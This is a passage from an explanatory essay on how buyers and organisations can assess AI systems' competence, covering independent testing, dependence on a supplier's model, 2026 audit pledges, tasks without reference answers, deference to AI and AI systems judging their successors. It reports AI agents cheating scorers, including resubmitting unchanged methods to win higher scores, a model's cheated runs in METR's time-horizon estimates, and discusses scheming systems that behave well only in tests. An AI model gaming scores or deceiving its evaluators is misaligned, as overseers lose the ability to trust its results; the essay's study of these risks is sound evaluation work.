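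IDx-DR's developer paid for the system's trial but reduced these conflicts by letting an outside company control the trial. A buyer can go further by drawing the test cases from its own records, so the developer has no influence over them. It can also have someone outside the purchasing department choose the assessor, and pay the assessor in advance, whatever the result. The contract should let the assessor publish its findings and should specify in advance what the supplier may redact, such as customers' names or security flaws.

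These measures cost money, and a small clinic may not be able to run its own test. Several clinics could share an assessor and pool their cases. They would still need enough cases from each site to reveal local differences, and someone would have to protect the patients' data.

### When the user cannot do without the system

An organisation can also depend on the system so heavily that it cannot act on a bad result. Suppose the refund model deteriorates, its extra errors cost the retailer and its customers £10,000 a month, and the supplier needs a year to fix the fault. Leaving the model in place until then would cost them £120,000.

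| | Some staff still do the task | The retailer has dismissed the team |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of taking the work back for a year | £80,000 | £240,000 |
| Cost of leaving the model in place | £120,000 | £120,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Withdraw the model | Keep the model |

The evidence about the model is the same in both columns, but in the second, the managers who hear about the fault from a reviewer will have too much to lose by acting on it. They may instead question the test, or lower the pass mark before the next one.

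Having some staff who stay in practice also makes it feasible for the retailer to withdraw the model. The retailer can keep its records in a form that another supplier's system can read, and occasionally practise a day without the model. The practice day requires overtime pay and may delay some refunds, but if staff can't manage it, the retailer learns that its plan for withdrawing the model won't work.

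A second supplier makes the organisation less dependent on the first, although its model may make the same mistakes.

### The audit laws and pledges of 2026

Most of the new commitments to independent checking in 2026 concern the companies that build the most capable models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to match this at OpenAI. Evaluators inside a company can see far more than outsiders, which addresses part of the access problem. But they need the company's permission to work there, and a pledge alone does not settle who pays them or what they may publish.

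On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. State legislators have also taken up AI oversight, in Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405 and SB 813. Like the accord, these measures are aimed at developers and their models, not at one buyer's use of them.

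None of this shows whether a model can decide a retailer's refund claims. An auditor could confirm that a developer follows all its internal controls without seeing a returns policy. To judge competence, the auditor would have to test the retailer's whole system, including instructions and tools that the developer may never have seen.

Such audits could still help a buyer indirectly. If an auditor checked how a developer runs its benchmarks and records changes to its models, the retailer would have more reason to trust the published scores when choosing which models to test, and to believe the supplier when it says nothing has changed since the last review.

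## Judging competence at tasks whose results cannot be checked

Tests, audits and reviews depend on someone eventually being able to tell whether a decision was right, which is impossible for some decisions. Suppose a medical research charity lets an AI system choose which 40 of 400 proposals to fund each year. A funded project may take five years to produce results, and a rejected one never produces any. Even with results, scientists may disagree about whether a project was worth the money.

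*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is also fuzzy, but people do it reliably, so their answers can serve as reference answers. Their judgements about which research to pursue are too unreliable for this. For example, most 19th-century physicists believed, despite a lack of evidence, that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and a panel of them would have marked a sceptical AI system wrong.

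The charity can still write a task scope and choose a comparator, but it needs something to replace the reference answers.

### Substitutes for a reference answer

The most convincing substitute is a past problem whose answer people now know but the system does not. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after the system's training data ends. If the training data ended six months ago, the charity can use only the grants that have reported since then, about 20 cases. Even if the system predicted all 20 correctly, its failure rate could still be as high as 14%. The system also knows about several years of related discoveries that the original panel did not, which makes old proposals easier to judge than new ones.

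*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests testing a system on research that people finished but never published. The system can't have read the answer, but it may be marked down for finding a better one than the researchers did.

Blind comparison, in which experts judge work without knowing who or what produced it, removes prejudice for or against AI but not disagreement among the experts. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). If each paper had a right decision and the committees made independent mistakes equally often, each committee was wrong about 15% of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.25). A perfect system would then match a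 committee only about 85% of the time. If the committees also shared some mistakes, each was wrong more than 15% of the time.

Developers can exploit blind review by submitting many papers and reporting only the acceptances, so the charity should fix the number of comparisons in advance and count them all. Training on human approval is a harder problem because it teaches a system to produce work that looks right, whether or not it is. Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

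Most uncheckable tasks have some checkable parts. The charity can verify that the system read each budget correctly and applied the eligibility rules, and reject a system that did not. A system that passes these checks can still choose dull projects.

Combining the parts also takes judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that support the same conclusion but share an unnoticed assumption. Suppose each result is three times as likely if the conclusion is true as if it is false. Ten independent papers would raise even odds to 59,049 to 1. If the results all depend entirely on the shared assumption, the ten papers provide only as much evidence as one, and the odds are 3 to 1.

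Checking whether a system makes the same decision when a proposal is rephrased is an easy way to find errors, but it cannot show that the system is competent. Suppose the charity rewrites 200 proposals without changing their content, and the system reverses its decision on 24 of them. Unless a proposal is so finely balanced that either choice is reasonable, one of the two decisions on it must be wrong. The system therefore got at least 24 of its 400 decisions wrong, or 6%. If it had reversed none, it could still have been wrong every time.

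A track record eventually includes real outcomes, but the charity may have replaced the system several times before the first five-year results arrive. Early signs, such as whether a project recruits enough patients in its first year, come sooner but favour safe projects. An AI system can build a record faster than a person. At 50 times human speed, a rate Redwood Research considers plausible for future systems, a one-month trial would produce about four years of work, but checking that work might take people months or years.

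Learning from a track record also requires surviving the mistakes in it. The charity can survive a few bad grants, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the same can't be assumed of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend. A wrong conclusion there, they argue, could lead someone to release a dangerous system.

The last substitute is to infer competence at tasks people cannot check from performance on tasks they can. Redwood Research proposes testing systems trained under deliberately weak supervision. A developer could train a system on marks from hurried reviewers, then have experts spend a day on each piece of its work. If the hurried reviewers give the work 90% and the experts give it 70%, the system has partly learned to satisfy hurried reviewers. Repeating this with different levels of supervision and lengths of task would give a curve that the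 developer could extrapolate to harder work.

This is the most promising way to learn about work that nobody can check, but nobody can confirm that the curve continues past its last measured point. Like a general benchmark score, it gives a starting expectation but does not show that the system meets a pass mark.

### One model, two kinds of research

Kirgis and colleagues had experts mark AI agents' work on unseen problems. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data reaching a model called TabPFN. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing credits. An author of each original submission led the review of the agent's paper.

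| Score from the original authors | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents did the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck.

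Their research judgement was much worse. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no approach of that kind could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. Both papers were bad, so the study cannot show whether the tool recognises good research or rejects everything.

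Two failures in two attempts are statistically compatible with a success rate of up to 78%, so the written reviews are better evidence than the count. The reviewers, however, knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They reran the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw many of the same failures, though newer models may do better.

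Claude Opus 4.8 was much more successful when its research had a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used it to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and receiving scores on three to five benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

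(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would therefore score zero, so the agents had to make progress on every benchmark to succeed.

For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of about 150. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance, with a standard deviation of three points, the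 top scorer would look about eight points better than it was.

Both studies used the same model, so the difference between them must have another cause, possibly the kind of feedback. In the scored study, agents received a score after each attempt that showed whether an idea had worked, while the agents writing papers had to decide for themselves which criticisms mattered. The standards also differed, because beating a one-shot idea is easier than writing a publishable paper. But an organisation that saw only the scored results would probably overestimate how well the model chooses what to study.

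Chen and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether results extend beyond the measured task. Improvements carried over to the unseen benchmark when the agents worked on several benchmarks, but not when they worked on only one. However, the unseen benchmark still measured the same fault, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research.

Even when a task has a scorer, people may have to decide what deserves credit. In June 2026, METR published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. The lowest presumably counts cheating as failure and the highest as success, so this choice changes the result more than twentyfold. Someone delegating work should use the lowest figure, because a system that tricks the scorer has not done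 the work. In research without a scorer, a system might mislead its reviewers instead, and they would have no second score to help them detect it.

### Deferring one task at a time

Some organisations may still defer to AI systems on such work, acting on a system's judgement where people cannot check it well themselves. In a post, Redwood Research considers an extreme case, in which AI systems do virtually all the work of building their successors and managing the dangers of powerful AI. Redwood calls this very risky but expects deference to become harder to avoid as systems improve, partly because developers that keep people involved in every decision will fall behind.

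People can defer to an AI system on some tasks before others. If a system is reliable at everything except strategy, people can keep making the strategic choices until a later system can take over. The charity might let its system choose among similar proposals in an established field but leave scientists to decide whether to enter a new field.

To merit full deference, AI systems would have to be good at messy work with poor feedback, such as anticipating safety problems and choosing between research directions. Redwood Research doubts that commercial pressure alone will produce these skills, because customers mostly reward results they can check quickly. The contrast between the two research studies somewhat supports this worry.

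According to the post, the competence of top human experts is a reasonable target. One objection is that those experts disagree strongly about AI risk, so at least some of them must be wrong. Redwood Research replies that mistakes by thoughtful experts would mostly slow the work down, and that people doing the work themselves would have the same disagreements. The second point is right, because the AI is being compared with human experts. The claim that mistakes would mostly cause delay is a guess. So is the post's estimate that well-prepared systems with about a month's lead would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. Redwood Research says it is very uncertain how anyone would calculate such a chance.

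The argument also assumes that someone has dealt separately with deliberate deception, so that the first trusted systems are not "scheming", meaning behaving well in tests while pursuing hidden aims. It assumes that neither tampering nor a system's awareness of being tested distorts the results. These are large assumptions. The post says that for a careful developer with months to prepare, most of the remaining risk probably comes from scheming.

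Redwood Research adds that whether to defer to a system depends on the alternatives, so a developer in a desperate hurry might reasonably rely on a system it doubts. Doing so may be the least bad choice, but the hurry is not evidence that the system is competent.

### Authorities that give no sign of failing

Philosophers have long asked when a person should accept an expert's judgement over their own. The simplest argument for always deferring to an expert is the expert's track record. Suppose a system is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions and its user about 80%, with independent errors. They disagree on 23% of questions, and the system is right in about five out of six of those disagreements. A user who overrules it in half of them, chosen at random, lowers their accuracy from 95% to 87.5%.

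In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) objects that AI authorities don't show the signs that reveal when a human expert is failing. A doctor may hesitate, contradict an earlier statement or depart from accepted methods, and a patient can then seek another opinion. An AI system can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, without showing doubt or giving reasons that a user can follow.

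Lange therefore proposes that users defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, but withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area in which someone has validated the system
- evidence suggests bias or recurring errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has a relevant reason that the system plausibly did not consider

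One reply is that signs of competence in humans are unreliable too. Confident experts are sometimes wrong, as physicists were about the aether, and a nervous doctor may be right. Another reply is that some AI systems now produce reasoning that people can inspect. Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to read their agents' reasoning and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of those agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

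These replies weaken the claim that AI systems give no signs at all, but written doubts help only if the system expresses more doubt when it is wrong. The reviewer of the Personas paper found it "dense and heavily hedged", to the point of hiding what the agent had done. If a system hedges everything, the charity cannot use its hedges to decide which grants to reconsider.

The argument for complete deference has a more basic weakness on uncheckable tasks, because it relies on a track record and a system has none where nobody can check its answers. Lange's rule places such questions outside the validated area, so the user should not defer to the system on them. The rule also depends on users having kept enough skill to recognise the other three situations.

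### Systems that judge their successors

Dependence is most extreme when AI systems also carry out the periodic reviews. Bowkis and colleagues describe a sequence in which Agent N helps people research and assess Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. At first, people set the direction and weigh the evidence. Later, their role resembles that of a funding body reading a laboratory's reports.

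Redwood Research hopes that if the first trusted systems are sufficiently aligned, wise and competent, they will make their successors more so, even if they begin with some faults. The post calls this condition a "Basin of Good Deference", because a ball placed anywhere inside a basin rolls towards the bottom. Redwood concedes that nobody knows how the basin works, how easy it is to reach, or whether it exists.

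Joshua Clymer made a related argument in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (February 2025), one of the plans on which Bowkis and colleagues based their sequence. Both Clymer and Redwood Research start from systems about as good as top human experts. The Redwood post focuses on which skills those systems need and how to test them, while Clymer's argument about competence focuses on keeping each later step small, so that no system has to judge one very different from itself. A system that can do three months of an expert's work builds and checks one that can do six months of work, which builds and checks one that can do a year. After seven doublings, the newest system can do 32 years of work.

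Small steps help only if each system can judge the next. Several systems with three months each may not be able to check a six-month project, because some problems take one long chain of thought that nobody can divide up. Mistakes can also accumulate. Suppose each handover lowers quality by *d* points, and the new system then repairs a share *r* of the total shortfall. Over many generations, the shortfall settles at

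*d*(1 − *r*) / *r*

If each generation adds 5 points to the shortfall (*d*) and then repairs half of the total, the shortfall settles at 5 points. It settles at 20 if each generation repairs only a fifth, and grows by 5 points per generation if none repairs anything. The claim that there is a basin therefore depends on *r*, the fraction repaired, which nobody has measured for work that cannot be checked.

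For errors that a system shares with its successor, *r* may be close to zero. If the first system undervalues unfashionable research because the people who trained it did, it may approve a successor that does the same, and each further approval adds almost no evidence. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to share more errors than human researchers do, because the systems may share training data and methods. They also expect some mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

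An early experiment shows that a system can improve a somewhat stronger successor on measured faults. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result scored 65% on an automated audit of ten faults, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But people had chosen the ten faults and the audit beforehand, so Sonnet 5 did not have to decide what would make a successor good.

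A charity in this position needs some evidence that doesn't come from its succession of AI systems. Otherwise, it learns from an annual review only that the old system approves of the new one. Unlike the retailer, it has no original staff result to compare each new system with. But it could keep a sealed set of problems whose answers emerged too late for any of the systems to have learned them, and have scientists add new ones each year. It could also plant errors in the evidence for a new system and count how many the older one finds, much as Bowkis and colleagues propose for bodies of AI-generated research. If the older system misses most of them, the charity should not accept its approval of the new one.
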